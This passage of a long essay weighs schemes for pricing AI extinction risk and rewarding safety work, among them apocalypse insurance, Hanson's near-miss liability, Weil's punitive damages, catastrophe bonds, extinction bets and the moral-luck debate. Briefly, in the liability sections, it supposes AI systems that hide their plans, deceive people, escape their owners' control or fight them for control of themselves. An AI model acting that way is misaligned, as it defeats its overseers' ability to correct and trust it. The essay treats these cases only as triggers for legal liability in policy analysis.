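Grants are also a poor way to restrain the company head, since anyone else with a dangerous system could ask for the same payment to stand aside, so she needs to face a charge instead. Weil makes a similar distinction in *The limits of liability* (2024). He argues that liability suits risks a company imposes on other people but won't produce enough safety research, because everyone can use a discovery and its author can rarely keep it secret. He suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy for research.

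### Insurance against the end of the world

If a law required AI companies to insure against destroying the world, the insurance would cost almost nothing. An insurer would normally charge at least $10 billion to cover a 1% chance of a $1 trillion payout. But it would never have to pay out after human extinction, so it could charge very little and would have no reason to check whether the company was being careful.

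In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that anyone who risks destroying the world should immediately pay everybody they endanger. He compared this to planes flying over houses. Each plane has a tiny chance of crashing into a home, and in principle the airline could pay the residents a tiny amount for accepting that risk, which would give it a reason to use safer planes. Similarly, an AI company's payments would depend on its conduct, and reckless projects would cost more than it could afford.

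Soares called this "apocalypse insurance", though critics replied that it isn't insurance if it pays out in advance. It is closer to a fee for imposing a risk. Charging the company head in advance covers the cases where her launch kills everyone and nobody is left to charge her. If the world is worth 20 years of its output, or roughly $2,400 trillion, she would owe $120 trillion before she could start, because launching lowers humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points. That is about a year's output for the whole world, so she could not pay and would have to stand aside.

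Soares didn't expect anyone to adopt the idea. He thought the world lacked the means to coordinate it, and in practice he favoured an international halt to AI development, enforced by governments.

### What the charge would come to

A commenter on Soares's proposal estimated the total bill. The commenter took the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, valued the world at 20 years of output, and divided the charge into 77 equal yearly payments. With output of about $100 trillion a year, the calculation is

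0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion / 77 = about $99 billion a year.

World output is now about $120 trillion, and 74 years remain until 2100, so the same method gives $123 billion. As the commenter noted, this ignores the value of human life. The table also shows how the figure changes if each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the American figure Jones uses, and if the risk is 3%, the median forecast of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

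| Value of the world | Yearly charge at 0.38% risk | Yearly charge at 3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of output | $123 billion | $973 billion |
| 8 billion lives at $10 million each | $4.1 trillion | $32 trillion |

The American figure is probably too high for poorer countries, where people can afford to spend much less on their own safety. Even so, reasonable choices can change the bill more than a hundredfold.

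Equal payments are also a mistake if the danger comes early. If AI destroyed the world at the end of 2030, the companies would have made only 4 of the 74 payments. It would be better to charge for each risk just before a company takes it. Trout (2024) proposed something similar. Developers of large AI models would pay the US government a fee for every training run (the process that creates a model), and Trout recommended basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for improvements in algorithms.

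The government could charge companies for computing power, which is easier to measure than recklessness, but a careful company would then pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout argues that even crude prices can help, because a company that does more of a dangerous activity still pays more. A charge on computing power might slow the whole industry, but it would not persuade the company head to leave the job to her more careful rival unless the rival needed less computing power.

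Critics of apocalypse insurance also doubted that anyone could find the right price. An ordinary insurer that charges too little finds out when it loses money on claims, but an official who undercharged for the risk of extinction would never find out. One critic worried that officials with the power to charge people for harm they hadn't yet caused would use it against harmless activities. By the commenter's figures, an action with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would cost about $1 million a year, and nobody can measure a probability that small.

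Some people might refuse any price. Another commenter would accept a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but not for any amount if they already had $50 million. Jones's 7 − 1/c formula also implies that even unlimited wealth can compensate an average person for at most a one-in-seven risk of death, and someone who already consumes ten times the average for at most a 1.4% risk. If everybody had to agree, one rich person could therefore stop a project that most people wanted. A government could avoid this by setting the price itself, but then the trade would not be voluntary, as Soares had described it, because people would be compensated for a risk they might never have accepted.

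Soares suggested that companies could pay partly with a share of the wealth their technology produces. The first commenter thought this loophole made the plan almost worthless. Suppose OpenAI intended to keep 10% of the universe and give the rest to humanity. It could settle a bill of $100 billion a year by keeping 9% instead, since 1% of the universe is surely worth more than that, and carry on exactly as before.

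But the company pays only if its gamble succeeds. A promise like this therefore just reduces the company head's reward, and giving up a tenth will stop her only if the full reward was barely large enough to tempt her.

Yet refusing payment of this kind could stop projects that everyone should want. The commenter imagined a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia, which no company could afford to pay for in cash. A charge based on expected social value would solve this problem, because it would subtract the benefits to other people before setting the bill. As Soares noted, somebody else might offer the same benefits a little later and more safely, and the company should then get credit only for what it adds to that baseline. The company head adds nothing, because her rival offers better odds.

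### Charging for near misses

Another approach is to wait for an accident that the courts can still deal with and charge extra if it could have been much worse. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone before its owners can stop it. Such a disaster would require many things to go wrong at once, so Hanson expects many more near misses than disasters. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being able to do much damage. Companies that had to pay heavily for near misses would try to prevent them, and the same precautions should make a disaster less likely.

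Hanson would make owners liable even if they had been careful, because courts cannot yet tell what proper care would be. He would also require them to carry insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims and lawmakers choose the values of M and F. N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from other people. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

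Hanson gives no values for M and F. The table shows the damages for $10 million of harm if M is $1 million.

| Conditions that contributed (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $88 million | $297 million |
| 8 | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

M ensures that a company pays something for a close call that does almost no harm. If F is 3 and all eight conditions apply, the bill is at least $6.6 billion. Hanson later added that victims should get little more than D, meaning the harm itself, and that the rest should go to a much wider group. (He presumably meant H, since D is the whole amount.)

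This formula is attractive because a jury can answer eight fairly simple questions without estimating the chance of extinction. But the answers may have little to do with that chance. A weak AI system could meet all eight conditions without being able to threaten anyone's life. Each condition that lawyers argue over would also double or triple the amount owed.

A response, also called *Foom Liability*, says that Hanson's plan at first seemed to its author like a near-total ban on AI with human-level abilities. On reflection, the author came to prefer it to any likely ban or pause, and wanted the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

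Weil's punitive damages depend on an explicit estimate of the risk. The basic idea came up earlier with the drug trial, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* adds a formula for dividing the bill among victims:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

Here S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is now the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, rather than a count of conditions. CP is the harm to this victim, and CT is the total harm the company could be expected to pay for. EP measures how closely this victim's injury is connected to the larger danger, and EA is the average of that measure for all injuries. If precautions that halve this victim's expected injury also halve the danger, EP is 1. If the same precautions reduce the danger by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

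Weil's example is an AI system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. If the world is worth 20 years of output, N is $2.4 billion. If CT is $24 million, the multiplier N/CT is 100. A victim who suffers $100,000 of harm then gets $10 million in punitive damages if the connection to the larger danger is average. If EA is 0.5, someone whom the system deliberately deceived might have an EP of 1 and get $20 million. Someone hurt by an ordinary software fault might have an EP of 0.2 and get $4 million.

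Weil suggests estimating N by testing AI models for specific routes to catastrophe. If a model has a 10% chance of being able to follow a route, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying if it can, the risk from that route is one in a million. Adding up the risks gives a minimum figure, since testers may have missed some routes. Testers can use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but not to change the probabilities. N has to be what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the company had, or should have had, when it acted.

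Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has done, but this would make the charge too small if the accident was unlikely. Suppose an accident had a 10% chance of causing $240 million of harm, so CT was $24 million. If the accident happens, the correct multiplier of 100 gives total punitive damages of $24 billion. The company has a 10% chance of paying this, so it pays the correct average of $2.4 billion. A court that used $240 million for CT would charge only $2.4 billion in total, or $240 million on average.

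But the correct bill can soon become too large to collect. If the chance of the same accident were 1 in 1,000, the company would owe $2.4 trillion after it. The company would again be judgment-proof, and it could reach that position by preventing small accidents without making extinction any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that companies might do this, and he wanted the formula to give great weight to EP for this reason. That makes companies work hardest to prevent the accidents most closely linked to the danger, but it doesn't help if there are no accidents. Weil also says his method fails for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning. The company head's launch may be such a danger, since it either saves the world or ends it.

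### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes that could bankrupt them. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. An AI company would pay the investors a yearly fee called a coupon. If a specified disaster happened, the entity would use the investors' money to compensate victims. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get it back.

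Reti and Weil estimate that investors could expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, investors would also want a premium of four to six times that amount, so the coupon would be 10% to 14% of their investment. If five AI companies each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

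The coupon would depend partly on an independent index of each company's safety, so careless companies would pay more even before anything went wrong. If a poor rating raised the coupon from 10% to 14%, the company would pay an extra $4 million a year for $100 million of cover. Avoiding that charge might pay for some extra testing, but it is unlikely to change the mind of someone who hopes to win a race for control of the future.

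Investors would also ignore extinction when setting the price, for the same reason as insurers. The bonds could still make extinction less likely if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent larger ones, as Reti and Weil expect. If the bonds paid out when industry-wide losses passed a certain level, nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but careful companies would share the cost of a reckless one's failure. Waiting for a court's decision would identify the responsible company more accurately but take much longer.

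### Insurers and the law in late 2026

AI companies already struggle to buy enough insurance for disasters far smaller than extinction. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says the reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million. The response to Hanson called for 200 to 2,000 times as much. The head of Testudo, which specializes in insuring AI, told the newspaper that the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that such cover didn't exist.

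OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

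Insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings across 49 US states by mid-2026. According to CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, from December, predicts that the exclusions will spread to policies that protect company directors.

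CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government scheme, like the one for nuclear power, to absorb catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot. If companies got this protection for free, they would have even less reason to be careful. Trout's alternative is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Because each company would help pay for its rivals' accidents, it would have a reason to make sure they took precautions.

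Trout uses nuclear power to show that insurers can price a new danger with little data. In the 1970s, insurers put the risk of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor runs, which was roughly right, while a government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. But reactor accidents do happen and insurers have to pay for them, which isn't true of extinction. A mutual insurer, which is owned by its members, would care about extinction only as much as they did.

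The law has moved more towards openness and testing than towards charging for risk. Trout reports that California now requires major AI companies to tell the government what safeguards they have, but that the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have clarified developers' liability for some catastrophes. Weil's proposal needs larger changes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he says courts would have to award punitive damages even when nobody had been malicious or reckless. The version he was due to present at Harvard College in February 2026 also required more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities.

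On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests of the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants a power to block a model's training or use if its abilities have advanced beyond its safeguards. Companies that followed the new rules would remain liable for harm. With such a power, officials could block the company head's launch without putting a price on the world, but they would still have to judge how dangerous her system was.

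### Why a deposit doesn't help

Readers of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's criticism of impact markets suggested requiring collateral that people would lose if their project did harm. This can work for ordinary accidents because it ensures that the money is there when victims need it. It fails against extinction because the owner would lose the collateral only if humanity died out, when she couldn't use the money anyway.

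Suppose the company head has to deposit $1 billion before she launches. She gets it back if her system works. If the system fails, she loses the money, but she is dead and has no use for it. The deposit therefore costs her only the interest she could have earned, $50 million a year at 5%, whether her system has a 10% or a 90% chance of working. A nonrefundable $1 billion fee would cost her the full amount even if she succeeded.

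The survivors could make a deposit more useful by returning it only to people whose decisions had been reasonable when they made them. The company head would then lose her $1 billion in the futures where her system worked, if the assessors recognized that the launch had been reckless. Like taking away part of her share, this would penalize her after the event, but she couldn't avoid it by spending or hiding the money first.

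### Payment in stages

Rewards can also come before all the danger has passed. The Impact Markets team considered paying people each time humanity reached a milestone, such as surviving another year, surviving the arrival of AI that can do most of what people can, and surviving a year after that.

Suppose the chances of reaching these milestones are 95%, 40% and 15%. The programmer's payment for each one could have an expected value of a third of her $50,000.

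| Milestone | Chance of reaching it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Another year | 95% | $17,500 |
| Arrival of human-level AI | 40% | $41,700 |
| One year later | 15% | $111,100 |

If humanity reaches all three, she gets about $170,000 in total, compared with $333,000 if she has to wait until the end. The early payments would have to depend on the expected value of her work, since humanity's survival for another year is weak evidence of whether she helped. Someone would also have to fund them before the survivors have any resources to share.

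A chain of retroactive funders could reward people before the outcome is known. In the team's example, the owners of a new company promise that if they become rich, they will buy the credit for good works from certain earlier funders. The company will have much more money in the futures where it succeeds, so the promise costs it little now. The earlier funders can pay people sooner because they expect to sell the credit later. The team suggested that if one in five projects fails in the meantime, the company might pay 120% of the earlier price. But the earlier funders would need 125% to break even, since they could sell the credit for only four projects out of five.

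With survivors as the last buyers in the chain, the price of the credit would rise as the danger passed. If the survivors promise $333,000 for the programmer's work, a funder who cares about the average return would pay up to $50,000 for the credit today, about $53,000 after the first year, and $125,000 when human-level AI arrives. These prices ignore interest. By selling today, the programmer would get her money without waiting to see whether anyone survives.

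Selfish savers would pay even more today, because if everyone dies they lose nothing they could have used. If the programmer could sell to enough of them, the survivors would need to promise only $50,000 plus interest. The same reasoning that would make certificates for a deadly project so expensive would make a good project cheap to fund here. But savers who buy in order to resell need to know only what the survivors, as the last buyers, will pay for. The whole chain will therefore finance gamblers if the survivors reward results, and people like the programmer if they reward expected value.

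The Impact Markets team tried for about two years to start such a scheme but never succeeded. It could no longer find retroactive funders after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had supported effective altruism.

### Bets on the end of the world

A bet on extinction can work in much the same way if the optimist pays first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes one such bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if people are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

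At first sight, this suggests that Yudkowsky thought the chance of doom was at least 50%, since he would repay $200 half the time and that averages $100. But he also had the use of the money for 13 years. If money earns interest at a rate r above inflation and the bet lasts n years, he breaks even when the chance of doom is

1 − (1 + r)^n / 2.

Caplan describes a second bet with Greg Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The table rounds the length of this bet up to four years.

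| Bet | Break-even chance of doom with no interest | With 2% interest | With 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Colbourn, 4 years | 50% | 46% | 39% |

Colbourn's bet is therefore better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's, but neither figure shows exactly what the bettor believed. Yudkowsky wasn't betting only for money, since he asked Caplan to announce that the bet was an attempt to save the world by exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets.

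The $200 in the bet rises with inflation, so if prices go up by 2% a year, Yudkowsky will owe about $259 after 13 years. He would owe a bank $213 at 6% interest, so the bank would be cheaper if it were willing to lend. A commenter elsewhere called the bet a cheap loan by comparing the $213 with the unadjusted $200. Caplan thinks that people who truly expect doom should borrow heavily. In "What does it do to your daily life", from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no bank would make a large loan to someone who expected to be dead before repaying it.

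The bet is even weaker evidence of Caplan's beliefs. If the world ends, he can't collect his winnings, but he couldn't have spent his savings either. So if he would otherwise have saved the $100 and earned less than 5.5% a year above inflation, he gains from the bet however likely doom is. Caplan called it mainly a bet on interest rates, and said he would have given Yudkowsky the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

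Like a chain of funders, a prepaid bet moves money to the present from a future where people survive, and the money might improve their chances of surviving. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet with Colbourn, in which a sceptic gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Colbourn or his heirs must repay twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027.

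The sceptic has to trust that Colbourn will have the money. A commenter explained that asking Colbourn to set it aside would remove the point of the bet. Someone who expects doom would do better to give €10,000 of his own to PauseAI than to set aside €20,000 he never expects to get back so that somebody else will give €10,000.

Pessimists could avoid this difficulty by betting on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a ban on new data centres. They would then win in futures where they are more likely to be alive. Suppose a pessimist thinks such a ban has a 30% chance of passing, and that he has an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If money is useful to him only if he survives, he should pay up to 63 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the ban passes, because the ban passes in 24 of every 38 futures in which he survives. If enough people bet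 like this, the market price would be far higher than the ban's chances justify. Opponents would also have a financial reason to block the ban, since they could bet against it and win the pessimists' money.

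## Would survivors pay such rewards, and should they?

Once the danger has passed, the programmer has already given up her salary and done the work, so paying her the $333,000 cannot change what she did. The survivors may also have other uses for the money. If she expects them to keep it, the promise gives her no reason to take the job. Funders who might buy her credit in the meantime would also decline, because they need the survivors to buy it from them later.

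### Two temptations to break the promise

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but people would rather abandon it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in 1977, used patents as an example. A government wants inventors to expect a temporary monopoly, because otherwise they will invent less. But once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. Governments generally honour patents anyway, partly because they want people to keep inventing.

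Survivors who expected more dangers would have a similar reason to pay, since people they had cheated would be slow to help again. But in the future Hubinger imagined, an AI far more capable than people looks after everyone, so survivors may not need such help again.

Modest rewards would at least be cheap. Paying $333,000 each to a million programmers would cost 8 billion survivors about $42 each. The survivors might also be very rich by then. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the *AI 2040* scenario, in which people receive a "citizen's dividend" that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But even rich survivors would each prefer the others to pay, so the money would probably have to come from a tax.

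The survivors would also be tempted to pay the wrong people. They may feel much more grateful to the company head after a successful launch than to a researcher whose promising method failed while somebody else's worked. If they let gratitude decide whom to pay, they will reward results instead of expected value.

Doubt that the survivors will keep their promise discourages helpers more than gamblers. If the programmer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they will, she needs a promise of $3.3 million instead of $333,000. The company head can be more confident about her reward, since people will admire her without having promised to, and if her AI works she may control the resources herself.

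### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man stranded in the desert who offers a passing driver a large reward to take him home. He can pay only after they arrive, when he will no longer have a selfish reason to. He also cannot deceive anyone, so if he would break the promise, the driver will see this and leave him there.

Some decision theorists conclude that a rational hitchhiker pays when he gets home, because he got the lift by being someone who would pay. Survivors are in a similar position if people help them now in expectation of a reward. Hubinger was referring to this when he wrote that a later division of resources could have an "acausal influence", through people's predictions, on earlier choices.

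It is possible to work out how much a selfish survivor would be glad to have promised. Suppose a promise that everyone believed would raise humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 20%, and would cost each survivor a fraction f of her resources. If each unit of resources is worth as much to her as the last, the promise benefits her as long as

0.20 × (1 − f) > 0.15,

so she would give up as much as 25%. This is the same fraction, (p − p0)/p, as in the payment formula.

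The calculation changes if people today can barely tell whether the survivors will pay. Suppose they would put the chance of payment at 12% if the survivors were going to pay and at 10% if not. If humanity's chance of survival rises in proportion to their confidence in payment, it will be 15.6% with survivors who pay and 15.5% with survivors who don't. Willingness to pay then raises the chance of survival so little that the survivors would be glad to have promised at most about 0.6% of their resources.

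Leake and a critic disagreed in another forum discussion about whether survivors would pay such rewards. Leake expected whoever made advanced AI safe to repay the people who had slowed AI development, because whoever succeeded would have needed the extra time. The critic replied that people today don't know who will control the future, and can't inspect that person or AI closely enough to help only on the condition that they will be repaid.

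The critic refers to simple programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. PrudentBot also checks whether the other program would cooperate with one that never cooperates. If it would, PrudentBot takes advantage of it by not cooperating. A survivor who reasoned like PrudentBot would pay nothing to someone who would have helped without a reward.

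Leake answered that she didn't need certainty, because some people are likely enough to repay help that the possibility is worth acting on. The critic thought such people would repay out of a sense of reciprocity, not because of any decision theory. Why they pay makes little difference to the programmer. But if survivors reasoned like PrudentBot, the most sincere altruists would get nothing, and everyone else would have a reason to look mercenary.

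### Binding the survivors in advance

A promise would be easier to secure now, while nobody knows who will end up with the resources. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but a country that has already won has no such reason to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources before either knows which will dominate. In that scenario, AI systems that help the parties commit themselves and enforcement by third parties keep the agreement in force.

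AI companies could similarly agree that whichever of them wins will fund rewards for expected value. The company most likely to win would gain the least from signing, but it might still sign if it thought the rewards would make its rivals more careful. The agreement would also have to hold after AI arrives, and the winner could build its AI to ignore the agreement.

It isn't clear that property rights would survive either. *dos capital* collects several doubts, including Yudkowsky's question of why a superintelligence would care about human property law and Oliver Habryka's point that property has not been very robust to changes of this size in the past. Lermen's *on owning galaxies* (2026) also dismisses the idea that people will be able to exchange AI shares for galaxies. A reply to *on owning galaxies* argues that an AI might follow its developer's specification, which could leave existing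 property and money in place. Even then, later rulers might decide that the first owners had paid too little for their galaxies, and take them back.

### How people have repaid prevention

American voters have mostly failed to reward governments for preventing harm, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection.

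Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage before the next presidential election and about $15 in total. Yet Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that preparedness received only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, and relief 97%. By Healy and Malhotra's estimate, the $3 of every $100 spent on preparedness prevented about $45 of damage.

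Healy and Malhotra suggest several explanations. Relief mostly goes directly to individuals, while preparedness spending mostly pays for things everyone shares. Relief is also easier to notice, and journalists find it more interesting. A flood defence may not prevent any damage until after the president who paid for it has left office, and impatient voters may not care about benefits that far away. Nobody can see the damage a defence prevents.

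Survivors of a great danger would already be enjoying the benefit, so they would not have to be patient, and they could take as long as they liked to find out who had helped. But they would find it even harder to see what they had avoided, because they would have no similar planet to compare with Earth.

Other research is more encouraging. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate how much voters value preparedness. Route Fifty describes findings that people who oppose preparedness spending tend to lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages. Both suggest that survivors who understood what the programmer did might want to pay her. But voters can approve of flood defences in general without remembering who built them, and the programmer would need survivors to remember her.

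People who may have prevented nuclear war have received small rewards, and only decades later or after their deaths. In October 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who helped calm his submarine's captain during the Cuban missile crisis. That was 55 years after the incident and 19 years after Arkhipov's death, so his family received the $50,000. The next award went to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His family also received $50,000, 35 years after the alarm and a year after he died. In 2020, the institute honoured William Foege and the late Viktor Zhdanov for helping to eradicate smallpox, four decades after the world became free of the disease.

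These sums are tiny compared with the expected value of what the officers did. If a war would have killed 100 million people and Arkhipov reduced the chance of it by only one in a thousand, he saved 100,000 lives on average, and his family received 50 cents for each. The institute did not exist when Arkhipov and Petrov acted, so its award could not have influenced them, though it might encourage an officer in a similar position today.

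Petrov's superiors could have rewarded him at once, but they reprimanded him for failing to keep proper records. He later explained that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty warning system. Survivors might do the same if an AI company ended up in charge. Someone who had stopped that company from launching a dangerous system would deserve a large reward, but paying it would mean admitting that the company had nearly killed everyone.

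### Whether luck should count

Survivors might also refuse to follow the expected-value rule because they think results matter morally. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed this in two essays, both called "Moral Luck" and first published in 1976. Nagel argued that people ordinarily believe nobody should be judged for things outside their control, yet constantly make such judgments. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself much more if a child happens to run in front of his truck, although he has no control over whether one does.

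Williams's main example is closer to the company head's launch. He imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons his family to live on a tropical island, where he hopes to become a great artist. Gauguin can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the choice to Gauguin himself. Gauguin would know he had been wrong to go if he painted for years and turned out to have no gift, but if an injury on the journey stopped him from painting, he would never learn whether he had been right.

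Like Gauguin's talent, the soundness of the company head's system is a fixed fact that nobody knows yet. If the system works, she may look back and feel she was right to launch it. But Williams did not think success would necessarily let Gauguin justify himself to the family he had left. The survivors are more like that family, because she risked their lives without asking them. They can be glad her system was sound without owing her anything for the risk.

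### Punishment as a lottery

*The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, by the philosopher David Lewis, is the best-known attempt to defend judging people by results. Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis could find no good reason for the difference. The two men are equally wicked and dangerous. The law also can't deter successful attempts separately from failed ones, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a further choice about whether to succeed.

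One possible reason is that success suggests a more determined attempt. Lewis agrees that success is some evidence of determination, but thinks it is much too unreliable. He points out that courts could use the same reasoning to punish people by age if older criminals tended to be more determined than younger ones. Survivors who took success as a sign of good judgment would make a similar mistake, especially if the company head's records gave them better evidence.

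Lewis then suggests that punishing by results might be fair if we think of it as a lottery. If everyone who attempted murder had to draw straws, and only those who drew a short straw were put to death, they would all have imposed a risk of death on someone else and would all face a similar risk in return. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Lewis thinks the present system already works like this. A criminal enters the lottery by firing the gun, and whether he wins or loses depends on where the bullet goes.

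Lewis was not convinced by his own argument. He agreed that the criminals all face the same odds, but objected that in the end some die and others go free. He concluded that there is probably no adequate justification for punishing successful attempts more severely. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* is more sympathetic to the argument and compares the criminals to people who buy ordinary lottery tickets, who can't complain of unfairness when they lose.

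### When nobody draws the losing tickets

Lewis's argument works better for rewards if everyone who enters the lottery is trying to help. Suppose two researchers develop equally promising methods and only one method works. A results-based reward pays only one of them, but both had the same chance of winning, so the survivors can say they treated both alike. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that lotteries are fair because they give people with equal claims an equal chance. The researchers' claims are equal, so a lottery between them seems acceptable, though an expected-value reward would spare them the risk.

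The company head's claim isn't equal to theirs, and the lottery favors her. The table compares her with a researcher who raises humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 20%. As before, it assumes that her project and her rival's are independent and that survivors never collect charges from people who failed.

| Person | Effect on the chance of survival | Value of the ticket if survivors could pay and charge everyone | Actual value of the ticket |
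|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raises it by 5 percentage points | 0.05K | 0.05K |
| Company head | Lowers it by 5 percentage points | −0.05K | 0.085K |

The company head's ticket is therefore worth 70% more than the researcher's, even though she made everyone less safe. In Lewis's lottery, a criminal who draws badly is put to death, because the court is still there to punish him. Here a bad draw leaves nobody to impose a punishment, so the people who took the worst risks escape the penalties that were supposed to make the lottery fair.

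We can see the same thing by changing Lewis's example. Suppose that whenever a bullet hits its target, it also kills everyone who could have put the shooter on trial. Only shooters who missed would ever be tried, so a law that was lenient towards failed attempts would be lenient towards everyone it tried. To deter people from shooting, the law would have to punish failed attempts.

A student in the discussion recorded in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) raised a related objection to Lewis. If a lottery is fair whenever everyone has the same chance, it would be just as fair to punish people more severely when they miss than when they hit. The student felt this was wrong and concluded that the argument must contain a mistake. The objection seems right for murder. But survivors who wanted to charge anyone for reckless launches would have to do something equally odd, because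 they could charge only the reckless people whose gambles had saved them.

Walden, in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, applies similar reasoning to rescues. Some philosophers think that if we can save either one person or a larger group, fairness requires something like a coin toss. Walden replies that chance has already helped decide who is in which group, and that this can be as fair as tossing a coin. It might likewise be fair to let luck decide which of two researchers is rewarded, if it was pure luck whose method worked. But Saunders warns that a natural lottery may be biased, and suggests that this gives us a reason to hold an artificial one instead. The lottery that rewards the company head is biased in favour of dangerous projects.

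### What people deserve and what encourages them

Even an expected-value reward leaves a lot to luck. Nagel pointed out that people's circumstances, like their results, are often a matter of luck. Arkhipov could help prevent a nuclear attack only because he was on that submarine. An equally calm and brave officer on a different submarine during the crisis would get nothing under either rule.

Lewis thought luck in circumstances was easier to accept than luck in results, because it affects what people do. Someone who never meets a temptation never acts on it, while Dee and Dum act in exactly the same way. On this view, an expected-value reward removes the kind of luck that is harder to accept. But a survivor who wanted to give people only what they deserved might still object, because the brave officer on the other submarine deserves as much as Arkhipov.

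This objection doesn't apply if the purpose of the reward is to encourage people. The other officer had no chance to prevent an attack, so a reward could not have made him more likely to prevent one. Gratitude and encouragement can also call for different rewards in other cases. Someone who worked on AI safety only for the money may not deserve much gratitude, but the survivors have to pay her if they want people like her to do the work. Someone who would have done the same work for nothing may deserve more gratitude, even though the promise of a reward made no difference to her.

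If the survivors refused to pay the altruist, everyone else would pretend to have been selfish or demand a contract before helping. It is simpler to pay the altruist and the selfish woman the same for the same expected value. This also gives altruists some protection, since someone who sacrifices everything to help may otherwise end up poorer than people who did nothing.

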